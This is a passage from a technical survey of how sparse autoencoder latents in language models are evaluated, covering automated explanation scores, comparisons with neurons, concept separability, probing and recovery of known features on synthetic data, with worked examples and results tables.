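Testing on randomly chosen text would avoid the bias toward strong activations, but it works poorly for latents that rarely fire. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 640 tokens has a 94% chance of containing neither. The scorer can then get every answer right by always predicting that the latent is silent, whatever its description says. A latent that fires on almost every token has the opposite problem, because the test contains no text on which it should be silent.

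Bricken and colleagues ran into this when they tried to correct their own scores. Half of their test examples came from text on which the unit was known to fire, so they reweighted the tokens to match how often each kind occurs in ordinary text. Nearly all the weight then fell on tokens where the latents do not fire. Many latents' scores dropped close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less because neurons fire more often. With the correction, small errors also lower a score sharply. If a latent fires on one token in 100,000 and its description wrongly predicts firing on one in 1,000, only about 1% of the predicted firings are real, even if the description predicts every real one.

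Paulo and colleagues used equal numbers of firing and non-firing examples, which avoids all-negative tests but leaves the negatives too easy. Random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate a latent. If a latent fires on "the" only in physics texts, the description "physics" could score nearly as well as an accurate one, because the test may contain no other physics passages. A good score on random negatives therefore shows that a description has the right general subject, but not that it specifies exactly when the latent fires. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing negative examples from text that activates similar latents, and cite earlier work in which many descriptions did not distinguish a latent from its close neighbors.

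### Latents against neurons and other directions

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They compared the latents with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is least like a bell curve, which often means that most activations are near zero and a few are very large.

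In the early layers, the latents had clearly higher average scores than all the alternatives. By layer 4 they were only about as good as ICA, and in the final layer the advantage nearly disappeared. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to describe by their effects on the output, which the describing model was not given. When they tested only on random passages, all the scores fell, but the latents still scored highest. They also checked that the advantage did not come merely from the SAE filtering out weak activity along a direction.

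The residual stream's coordinates were no easier to explain than random directions, as one would expect if the stream has no privileged basis. Because the main comparison was in the residual stream, it did not compare latents with neurons. In MLP layers, which do have neurons, many latents were still easier to explain than the neurons, but a large share of the other latents never fired. The published MLP comparison used an SAE with only as many latents as neurons. Even in the residual stream, SAEs with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions produced latents with similarly high scores. High explanation scores alone are therefore not evidence for superposition.

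Bricken and colleagues compared latents directly with the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, described each latent or neuron from 49 examples across its activation range, including some in which the same tokens appeared in other contexts. Claude then used the description to predict activations for 60 new examples of nine tokens each. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and true activations, which compares only their order, or zero when Claude predicted the same value everywhere. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons, in agreement with Jermyn's ratings. However, latents from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had an even higher median score.

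The team also tested whether the same descriptions could be used to predict a unit's effect on the output. Claude was given 100 possible next tokens, half of them strongly promoted by the unit, and asked which would plausibly follow when the unit fired. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The model that wrote the descriptions had been shown the ten tokens each unit promoted most, but the test excluded them. Like the Arabic latent's effects, this result is hard to explain if the autoencoder is merely grouping similar texts.

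One possible objection to all these comparisons is that neurons fire much more often than latents. A unit that is nearly always somewhat active may be hard to describe for that reason alone. Paulo and colleagues therefore made the neurons artificially sparse, by keeping only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token and treating the rest as silent. The SAEs they used had roughly 30 to 70 latents active per token, so the stricter setting makes the two kinds of unit about equally sparse. They ran the comparison on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, two open models far larger than the one-layer transformer, and found these median scores:

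| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Any unit with a random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma: SAE with about 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma: SAE with about 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma: 32 most active neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma: 256 most active neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama: SAE on the residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama: SAE on the MLP layer's output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
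| Llama: 32 most active neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama: 256 most active neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Making the neurons sparser raises their scores a little but leaves most of the gap with SAE latents. In Gemma, the 32 most active neurons score 0.11 above random descriptions on fuzzing, while the larger SAE scores 0.25 above them. In Llama, the neurons barely do better than random descriptions. Keeping only the largest activations is an imperfect control because neurons differ in the typical size of their activations. It favors neurons whose activations are always large, and can exclude a neuron on text to which it responds clearly but weakly. The Llama SAEs, like those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, also do not reconstruct neuron activations, so they cannot break any particular neuron into parts.

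### Low scores and several functions

Like Jermyn's ratings, these scores cannot distinguish a neuron with several functions from one with no describable function, because in most procedures researchers ask for a single short description. Paulo and colleagues even instruct the describing model not to "make lists of possible interpretations".

A high score does not show that a unit has the described function either, because the tests measure only whether the description matches the text on which the unit fires. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested Bills and colleagues' descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron fires on all the text its description covers and on no other text, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles the described concept. Even the highest-confidence descriptions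 had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

A unit can also have a clear effect on the model's output even when the text that activates it has no clear pattern. One latent in Gemma makes the model produce words about reputation, but its inputs have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. To measure such effects, Paulo and colleagues increased a latent's activation, let the model generate text, and measured how much more likely a scoring model rated the description given the altered text than given ordinary output. This intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score across the latents they tested, so some latents that look uninterpretable by their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. They did not run the intervention test on neurons, so some low-scoring neurons may also have simple effects that the usual procedure misses.

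### Dominant latents

Average explanation scores give every latent equal weight, although some latents are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang measure the difference by a latent's dominance, its share of all latent activity on a given token x:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

A latent's dominance on a token is its share of the total latent activation. If three latents fire at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A latent's mean dominance is the average of this share over many tokens. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, which had from about 4,000 to 131,000 latents, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each token. In some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. Ten latents are 0.06% of an SAE with 16,384, so the average score will hardly change if they are hard to interpret.

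Their alternative, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), sorts latents into four equal groups by mean dominance and samples from each, so that the most dominant latents always form a substantial part of the evaluation. Dominance affects which latents are sampled and how the results are combined, but not a latent's own score, which comes from a new test. For each latent, DAME divides text into low, medium and high activation according to that latent's own distribution. The scoring model then reads one example from each level and has to put them in order using only the latent's description. The latent's score is the share of questions with a completely correct order, which guessing would achieve one time in six.

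With this design, every question contains both strong and weak activity, so no test is all negative. It also avoids a problem with scales that run from zero to a latent's maximum. If a latent usually fires at strengths between 1 and 9 but once reached 100, a scale with ten equal steps puts all its usual activations in the lowest step. Zhang and Wang gave each of 80 artificial latents a correct description and another that swapped high and middle activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80, while a ten-step scale did so for 67 and tests based on firing or fuzzing did so for at most 22.

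They then applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 latents. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average and the other three quarters 64.1%. About 65% of the SAEs showed a difference in this direction, and it was statistically very clear overall (p = 6.76 × 10⁻⁸). It also depended strongly on the design of the SAE:

| SAE design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant quarter minus the rest, in points |
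|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% | −4.0 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 60.5% | 62.1% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | +1.1 |

The JumpReLU result was not statistically significant, and Zhang and Wang suspect their training settings left too many of its latents active. The overall deficit persisted when they allowed longer descriptions, compared latents that fire about equally often, or changed the models that wrote and scored the descriptions. They also found it in artificial data with known concepts, where they did not need a language model to judge the answers.

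However, a difference of 2.3 points is small, and the most dominant latents still score far above the one-in-six chance level, so the result does not mean that SAEs fail on the latents that fire most. The ranking test also measures how well a description predicts how strongly a latent fires, which is not quite the same as whether the latent has one meaning, since a broad but coherent latent could be hard to rank. Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures activity inside the SAE rather than effects on the model's output. They did not score neurons in these comparisons, so their criticism does not narrow the gap between latents and neurons that the earlier studies found.

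Their other main finding is that dominant latents are more redundant. They counted two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors was at least 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs.

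Two latents can be redundant even if they rarely fire on the same text. In an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". In the test text they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their decoder vectors are similar (cosine similarity 0.74), although their encoder vectors are quite different (0.21). When Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither latent normally fires, both raised the score of the same chosen next token, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. They call this pattern feature sharding. An explanation test based on activating text could give both latents accurate and distinct descriptions, and therefore high scores, even though they have similar effects on the model's activations.

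## Whether one unit can tell two known concepts apart

Researchers can test a unit without relying on a written description of it. They take a concept that people have already labeled, such as "sports news" or "verb", and check whether the unit's activation differs when the concept is present. The same test works for a neuron, a latent or any other direction, but it covers only the labeled concepts.

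### The Jensen-Shannon distance

How well a unit separates two concepts depends on how much its activations on one overlap with its activations on the other. Let P and Q be the distributions of its activations on the two concepts, and let M be their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

where H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a distribution in bits. If the two concepts are equally common, the divergence is the average amount of information that one reading of the unit gives about which concept is present. The Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root.

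For example, a unit with only two levels might be low 80% of the time and high 20% on business news, and the reverse on sports news. The average of the two distributions is half low and half high, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the divergence is 0.28 bits and the distance, its square root, is 0.53. Someone who guessed the topic from this unit would be right 80% of the time. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

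In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) extended this to k concepts. They subtracted the average entropy of the k distributions from the entropy of their mixture, divided the result by its maximum possible value (log₂ k), and took the square root. A layer's separability score is the average over all its units. They used Gemma 2 2B and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model, with public JumpReLU SAEs for both. The concepts came from five datasets: four parts of speech, four news topics, six emotions, 14 encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) and seven kinds of name.

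| Units | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | DBpedia | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: base model | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma: 16,000 latents, L0 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| Gemma: 16,000 latents, L0 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma: 65,000 latents, L0 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| Gemma: 65,000 latents, L0 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
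| DeepSeek: base model | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek: SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

On every dataset, latents score higher than the base model's units, and at each width the sparser of the two Gemma SAEs scores higher than the other.

### Coordinates instead of neurons

Fereidouni and colleagues call the base model's units neurons, but these units are coordinates of the residual stream. The researchers define a neuron as a component of the hidden state, and they intervene on these units after the final layer has added its MLP output to the residual stream.

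Cunningham and colleagues found such coordinates no easier to explain than random directions, so a low score may be what almost any direction would get. The results are therefore evidence that latents separate these concepts better than nearly arbitrary directions do, but not that neurons mix several functions.

The size of the advantage is also doubtful because of a special rule in the score: a unit automatically gets 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept. Suppose a coordinate is at 10 on sports news and at 2 on the other three topics. It identifies sports perfectly but scores only 0.64, because it does not separate the other topics from one another. A latent that fires only on sports carries the same information and gets 1. With DBpedia's 14 categories, a coordinate that perfectly identified one category would score 0.31, below the average coordinate's 0.405.

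The rule especially inflates the scores of latents that rarely fire. A latent that fires on 1% of sports stories and on nothing else scores 1, although its silence on the other 99% is almost no evidence about the topic. If the silent cases were counted, its distance between sports and one other topic would be 0.07. In the Gemma SAE with the highest scores, the average latent fires on about 0.14% of tokens, compared with 1.7% in the one with the lowest. Some of the benefit of greater sparsity may therefore come from the rule.

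Even a fair separability score would not measure whether a unit is monosemantic. A neuron that always fires at 3 on Korean text and at 10 on citations responds to both, yet the distance between its activations on the two is 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this consequence, arguing that a unit with clearly different activations for different concepts may still count as monosemantic. A latent that detects full stops has one clear function but would score close to 0 on news topics.

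They also used a simpler measure, closer to the usual definition. For each concept, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation, then counted the units common to all the concepts. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in Gemma's base model and 18% in the SAE with 16,000 latents. But some coordinates of the residual stream are large on nearly all text, so they would be in the top 80 for every concept whatever their function.

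### Removing one concept and keeping the others

To test whether better separation is useful in practice, Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the model fail on one concept without harming the rest. Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability π that an activation came from the target concept, treating all concepts as equally common. It then multiplies the activation by 1 − π, unless the activation is far outside the concept's usual range. Using the two-level unit to remove sports would shrink a high activation to 20% of its value and a low one to 80%.

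Selectivity here is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. For news topics in Gemma, APP's selectivity was 35 percentage points with coordinates and 60 points with the latents of the widest, sparsest SAE. APP was more selective with latents than with coordinates in 38 of the 40 Gemma comparisons.

Simply setting the most active latents to zero worked much worse, and was more selective than doing the same to coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons. For parts of speech in the widest, sparsest SAE, it lowered accuracy by 67.6 points on both the target and the other concepts. The latents most active on one part of speech were evidently also important for the others.

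The results for the DeepSeek model are more mixed. APP was again more selective with latents than with coordinates on most datasets, but using latents did far more damage to general text prediction. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 4.2 when APP removed a news topic through the SAE and by only 0.2 when it did so through coordinates. All these interventions took place just before the matrix that produces the logits, so they show that the final prediction depends on the latents' directions, but not that earlier layers compute with them.

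Separability scores correlated with the selectivity of APP and three similar methods (r = 0.77). But the calculation pooled coordinates and latents, so much of the correlation could come from the general difference between these two kinds of unit.

### Words with two meanings

Ambiguous words are a harder test, because the token is the same and only the context distinguishes the meanings. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word for *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025). The word has the same meaning in half the pairs, as "space" does in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth", and different meanings in the other half, as when one of the sentences is about an astronaut walking in outer space.

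The test compares the latents that fire most strongly on the shared word in each sentence. The SAE is right about a pair if this latent is the same when the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and different when the meanings differ. In one of the SAEs tested, the strongest latent for "space" in the astronaut sentence promotes tokens such as "flight" and "gravity", while the strongest latent in the sentence about teeth promotes "Layout" and "vacated".

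Most of the SAEs were trained on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream is 768 numbers long. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With a ReLU SAE, accuracy rose from 60% with eight times as many latents as inputs to 67% with 64 times as many, and then leveled off.

They compared SAE designs by F1, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same strongest latent. Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest latent in which the meaning is also the same. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These are the results for the fourth layer:

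| SAE design | F1 | Recall | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 0.903 | 531 |
| JumpReLU, initial threshold 0.001 | 0.667 | 0.995 | 729 |
| JumpReLU, initial threshold 0.0001 | 0.659 | 0.980 | 831 |
| TopK, k = 384 | 0.655 | 0.620 | 383 |
| TopK, k = 192 | 0.617 | 0.754 | 190 |

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that designs with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction do not necessarily separate meanings better. The newer designs did even worse than their F1 scores suggest. If the same latent were always the strongest, whatever the word meant, recall would be 1, precision 0.5 and F1 0.667, and none of the newer designs beats that. F1 also ranks these designs misleadingly. The TopK SAE with k = 384 classified about 67% of the pairs correctly, as calculated from its precision of 0.69 and its recall, while the JumpReLU SAE with the higher F1 was at chance.

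None of these SAEs is sparse by ordinary standards. The JumpReLU versions have about as many active latents as the stream has dimensions, whereas the Gemma SAEs in the separability test have 93 to 285 active latents out of many thousands. The comparison is so far from normal use that it is weak evidence about JumpReLU and TopK as researchers usually train them. Public SAEs did not do consistently better, with accuracies of 66% on GPT-2 small, 51% on Pythia-70M and 52% on Gemma 2 2B.

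A low score can also occur because the test uses only the strongest latent. If a latent for nouns fires most strongly on "space" in both sentences, the test counts the meanings as confused even if a weaker latent separates them perfectly. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest comparing all active latents. The test also does not include neurons, and an ambiguous word is not a polysemantic neuron. A neuron could respond to both meanings of "space" or to neither.

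### Finding a concept in a few neurons

Earlier work had used labeled concepts to study real neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and more than 100 concepts. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict whether a concept is present from the model's activations. A linear probe on n neurons calculates

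score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

and predicts that the concept is present if the score is above zero. In sparse probing, at most k of the weights may differ from zero. With k = 1, the probe shows how well the best single neuron predicts the concept.

Some neurons told two concepts apart very well. The word "return" occurs in many programming languages, but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code. Setting a neuron that responds to French to zero in the smallest model raised the model's loss on French text by 8% on average and had almost no effect on other languages. In the largest model, removing a single neuron of this kind raised the loss by only 0.2%.

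The French neuron comes close to meeting the stricter standard for a function, since both its activity and its effect are specific to French. Gurnee and colleagues caution that they cannot prove it is monosemantic. It also fires on French names in other languages, and a search through billions of tokens could miss a second function on very rare text.

Other concepts needed several neurons. The phrase "social security" activated three neurons in one layer, each of which also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Adding their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. Suppose each neuron fires at 3 on "social security" and at 5 on some other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. No threshold on a single neuron can separate "social security" from the phrases that activate that neuron more strongly. But the sum of the three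 activations is 9 on "social security" and at most 5 on any other phrase.

A probe may also need several neurons when each neuron has one clear function. A probe for athletes, for example, might combine separate neurons for football, baseball and basketball. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish this case from polysemantic neurons sharing a concept by checking which neurons fire together. Only one of the sports neurons fires for a given athlete, whereas all three "social security" neurons fire on the phrase.

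### Probes on latents

If latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe should need only a few of them and should learn from fewer examples than a probe on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the full activation vector.

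They then imitated a researcher who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on held-out validation data. With SAE probes among the options, this procedure chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than without them. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

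Most of the probes used only the last token of each text, and in that setting SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%. Most of that gain disappeared when the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens, which lowered the figure to 8.7%.

These results are evidence against using SAEs to build classifiers, but weaker evidence against the claim that latents are easier to interpret. A probe on the full vector can use any direction, so it can use information that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a model's true features might help a probe only a little. They also did not compare latents with neurons.

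### Predicting a concept without representing it

In the same experiments, some latents predicted a concept for the wrong reason. Kantamneni and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. One latent identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78, although it fires on strings of numbers. Another distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while human texts more often ended in a space.

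In both cases, the latent responds to something that happens to accompany the label in this dataset. That is enough to predict the label well, but to represent the concept, the latent would also have to follow it when the accompanying pattern changes. For instance, ending every text the same way would remove the punctuation latent's advantage without changing who wrote the text.

A label can also be too broad. A latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not fire on the French phrase. It detects an English expression rather than the idea of a living room. The label was too narrow for one neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found. The neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare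 among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score.

A latent is sometimes more accurate than a dataset's labels. In a dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seems to fire on ungrammatical text. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, perhaps because the SAE had learned the latent without seeing the faulty labels.

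A unit may track a concept through every change of wording and still have no effect on how the model uses that concept, because a probe can read information that later layers don't use. Removing the French neuron therefore gave stronger evidence than any of these probing scores.

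## Recovery of features on artificial data where the answer is known

A test with labeled concepts compares an SAE with categories that people chose, and nobody knows whether the language model uses the same ones. If no latent matches "sports news", the SAE may have missed a feature, or the model may have no such feature. Artificial data removes this uncertainty. Researchers invent a set of feature directions, decide at random which features are present in each sample and how strongly, and add the directions up:

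x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each vᵢ is a true feature, and most of the strengths aᵢ are zero. The SAE trains only on the sums x. Afterwards the researchers compare its decoder vectors with the directions they started from, which serve as an answer key. The usual measure is the recovery of each true feature, meaning the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any decoder vector:

recovery(vᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, dⱼ)

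A recovery of 1 means that some latent points exactly along the feature. A middling value can occur even when the SAE has not separated two features. If a latent lies halfway between two features at right angles, its similarity with each is 0.71, so both features score 0.71. The measure also leaves out the encoder, so a latent can point in the right direction and still fire on the wrong samples.

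Sharkey and colleagues used this measure in 2022 in an early test of SAEs. They placed 512 true features in 256 dimensions, with about five active in each sample. An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all the features over an almost tenfold range of penalty weights. It also worked when it had several times more latents than there were true features. The result slightly surprised them, since an SAE might have reconstructed the data well with directions unrelated to the features, as happened when the penalty was too weak.

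Sharkey and colleagues then trained SAEs on the MLP neurons of a language model with 31 million parameters and got quite different results. SAEs of different sizes should agree on the directions if they have all found the true ones, but the average similarity between their latents never exceeded about 0.4. They suspected noise or too little training data, among other causes. But their artificial data was also easy, with only two features per dimension and few active at once.

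### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the task much harder. They represented 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The features fired independently, with an average of 20 active per sample. In one version, each feature was active in 0.625% of samples. In the other, frequencies had a long tail, from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

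| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three BatchTopK successes are the features with a recovery above 0.8. For comparison, the closest of 3,200 random vectors would have a similarity of about 0.34 with any given feature.

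The three designs that failed with equal frequencies still had an explained variance of about 0.67. This is little better than random decoder vectors could achieve, though Korznikov and colleagues describe it as reasonably strong. If an SAE with random decoder vectors used the 20 that overlap most with each sample, their squared cosines with the sample would add up to about S = 1.6. With strengths proportional to the overlaps and the best common scale, these vectors would explain roughly S/(1 + S), or about 0.6, of the variance. Random vectors can do this well because there are so many of them in a 100-dimensional space that some always lie close enough to a sample to be useful.

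With long-tailed frequencies, all four designs reached 0.71 and recovered almost exclusively the most common features. The rest matter little to the loss because the most common 43% of features account for about 98.6% of all firings. If TopK found exactly those, the 57% it missed would account for only 1.4% of firings.

### Whether the test is fair

The data is unusually crowded, with 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions. The simplest way to check for a feature is to take the dot product of the sample with the feature's direction. If every active feature has strength 1, the result is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, plus interference from the other active features. If the directions are random, this interference has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features will then have a dot product of at least 1, which is twice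 the number of features present. A simple encoder would therefore struggle to choose the right latents even if it knew every direction.

Real layers may have fewer active features per dimension than the artificial data. The same team trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with between 80 and 320 active latents for 2,304 dimensions, or 3 to 14 per 100 dimensions. But researchers choose those numbers, so they don't measure how many features are active in the model.

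Crowding cannot fully explain why the other three designs failed, because TopK recovered nearly all the features from the same data. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in applying its limit to a batch instead of to each sample. It could use the directions that TopK found, so it probably failed because of training rather than because of what the design can represent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified data, since it did not appear in their tests on real activations.

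The amount of data matters most for the rare features. In 15 million samples, for example, the most common feature would occur almost a million times and the rarest about 47 times. Korznikov and colleagues don't give the number of training samples in their description of the experiment, so it is hard to tell whether the SAEs could have learned the rare features with more data. The 7–9% result is good evidence that SAEs favor common features, but weaker evidence that they can't learn rare ones.

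### A larger test with related features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a public benchmark that is closer in size to a small language model and has some structure among its features. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to hierarchies. In a hierarchy, a specific feature can fire only when its parent does, as "golden retriever" would only with "dog", and two children of the same parent never fire together. Other features tend to occur together or apart.

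| | Sharkey and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features | 512 | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 256 | 100 | 768 |
| Active features per sample | 5 | 20 | 34 |
| Active features per 100 dimensions | 2 | 20 | 4.4 |
| SAE latents per true feature | Usually 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The benchmark is easier in two respects. By the same calculation as before, interference would almost never make an absent feature look as strong as a typical active one. Rare features also get plenty of data, because the lowest base frequency is one in 2,000 and the SAEs trained on 200 million samples. The benchmark is harder in that an SAE with 4,096 latents cannot give each of the 16,384 features its own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that width on the grounds that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

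Two scores measure how well the SAEs recovered the true features. The first is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, with each latent paired with a different feature. The second is the F1 of each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, with an F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly to each other. No design recovered the features perfectly.

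Logistic regression probes trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974. Each probe, like an SAE latent, only compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The activations therefore contain enough information for a latent-like detector to identify these features almost every time. SAEs fall short mostly because their training, which doesn't use the labels, fails to find such good detectors.

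Matching pursuit is a stronger encoder that chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. It explained the most variance of any design but scored poorly on both measures of feature recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its feature scores fell, because it was using accidental overlaps between feature directions to fit the data. Bricken and colleagues had kept their encoder simple partly because they were concerned about this kind of result.

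Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on the benchmark. TopK again did best, and the average similarity between its learned features and the true ones was 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100. Matryoshka did worst, at 0.31 and 0.38, although it came first in the benchmark's own tests. Those tests did not include plain TopK, used a different similarity score, and trained Matryoshka with an extra term to reduce dead latents. The ranking evidently depends on such choices, so neither paper settles which design recovers features best.

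Both teams argue that real models should be harder still. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reason that an SAE is unlikely to work on a language model if it fails on data where features are directions by construction. But real activations could be easier in some ways. Training shapes a model's feature directions and might place features that often occur together at right angles to limit interference, whereas both artificial datasets start from random directions. The datasets also contain no neurons. Their samples never pass through a nonlinearity, so nothing encourages a feature to line up with one coordinate. In a real MLP layer, a feature with its own neuron might be much easier to recover than these results suggest.

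### When L0 is too low

An SAE can recover features poorly when it is limited to using fewer latents than there are active features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that such an SAE can lower its error by mixing features that tend to occur together.

Take two true features, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), which always have strength 1 when present. An SAE has two latents but can use only one on each sample. It could learn A and B themselves, or the mixed directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The squared errors are:

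| Sample | Frequency | Error with A and B | Error with mixed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10% | 0 | 0.36 |
| B alone | 10% | 0 | 0.36 |
| A and B | 20% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With the correct directions, the SAE has to leave out one of the features whenever both are present. Each mixed latent includes some of the other feature, which adds a little reconstruction error when a feature occurs alone but removes much more when both occur together. Training therefore favors the mixed directions, although neither matches a true feature.

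The paper's smallest experiment has five features at right angles, with two active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, and the latents for those four took on a positive component of that feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the components became negative. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry could acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two subjects rarely occur together.

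A larger experiment used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. Judging SAEs by reconstruction at a given sparsity would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct one. Every latent in the trained SAE mixed features at this L0. At an L0 of 18, which is too high, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents remained correct. The paper's theorems, which cover the case where L0 is too low, show that the correct solution does not minimise the expected error and that small changes toward mixed latents reduce it.

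This mechanism doesn't explain why three designs failed on the 3,200 features, because L0 was correct and the features were independent in that test. It may well matter for language models, where nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that in their artificial data the decoder vectors overlap least when L0 is correct. They applied this indicator to language models and concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

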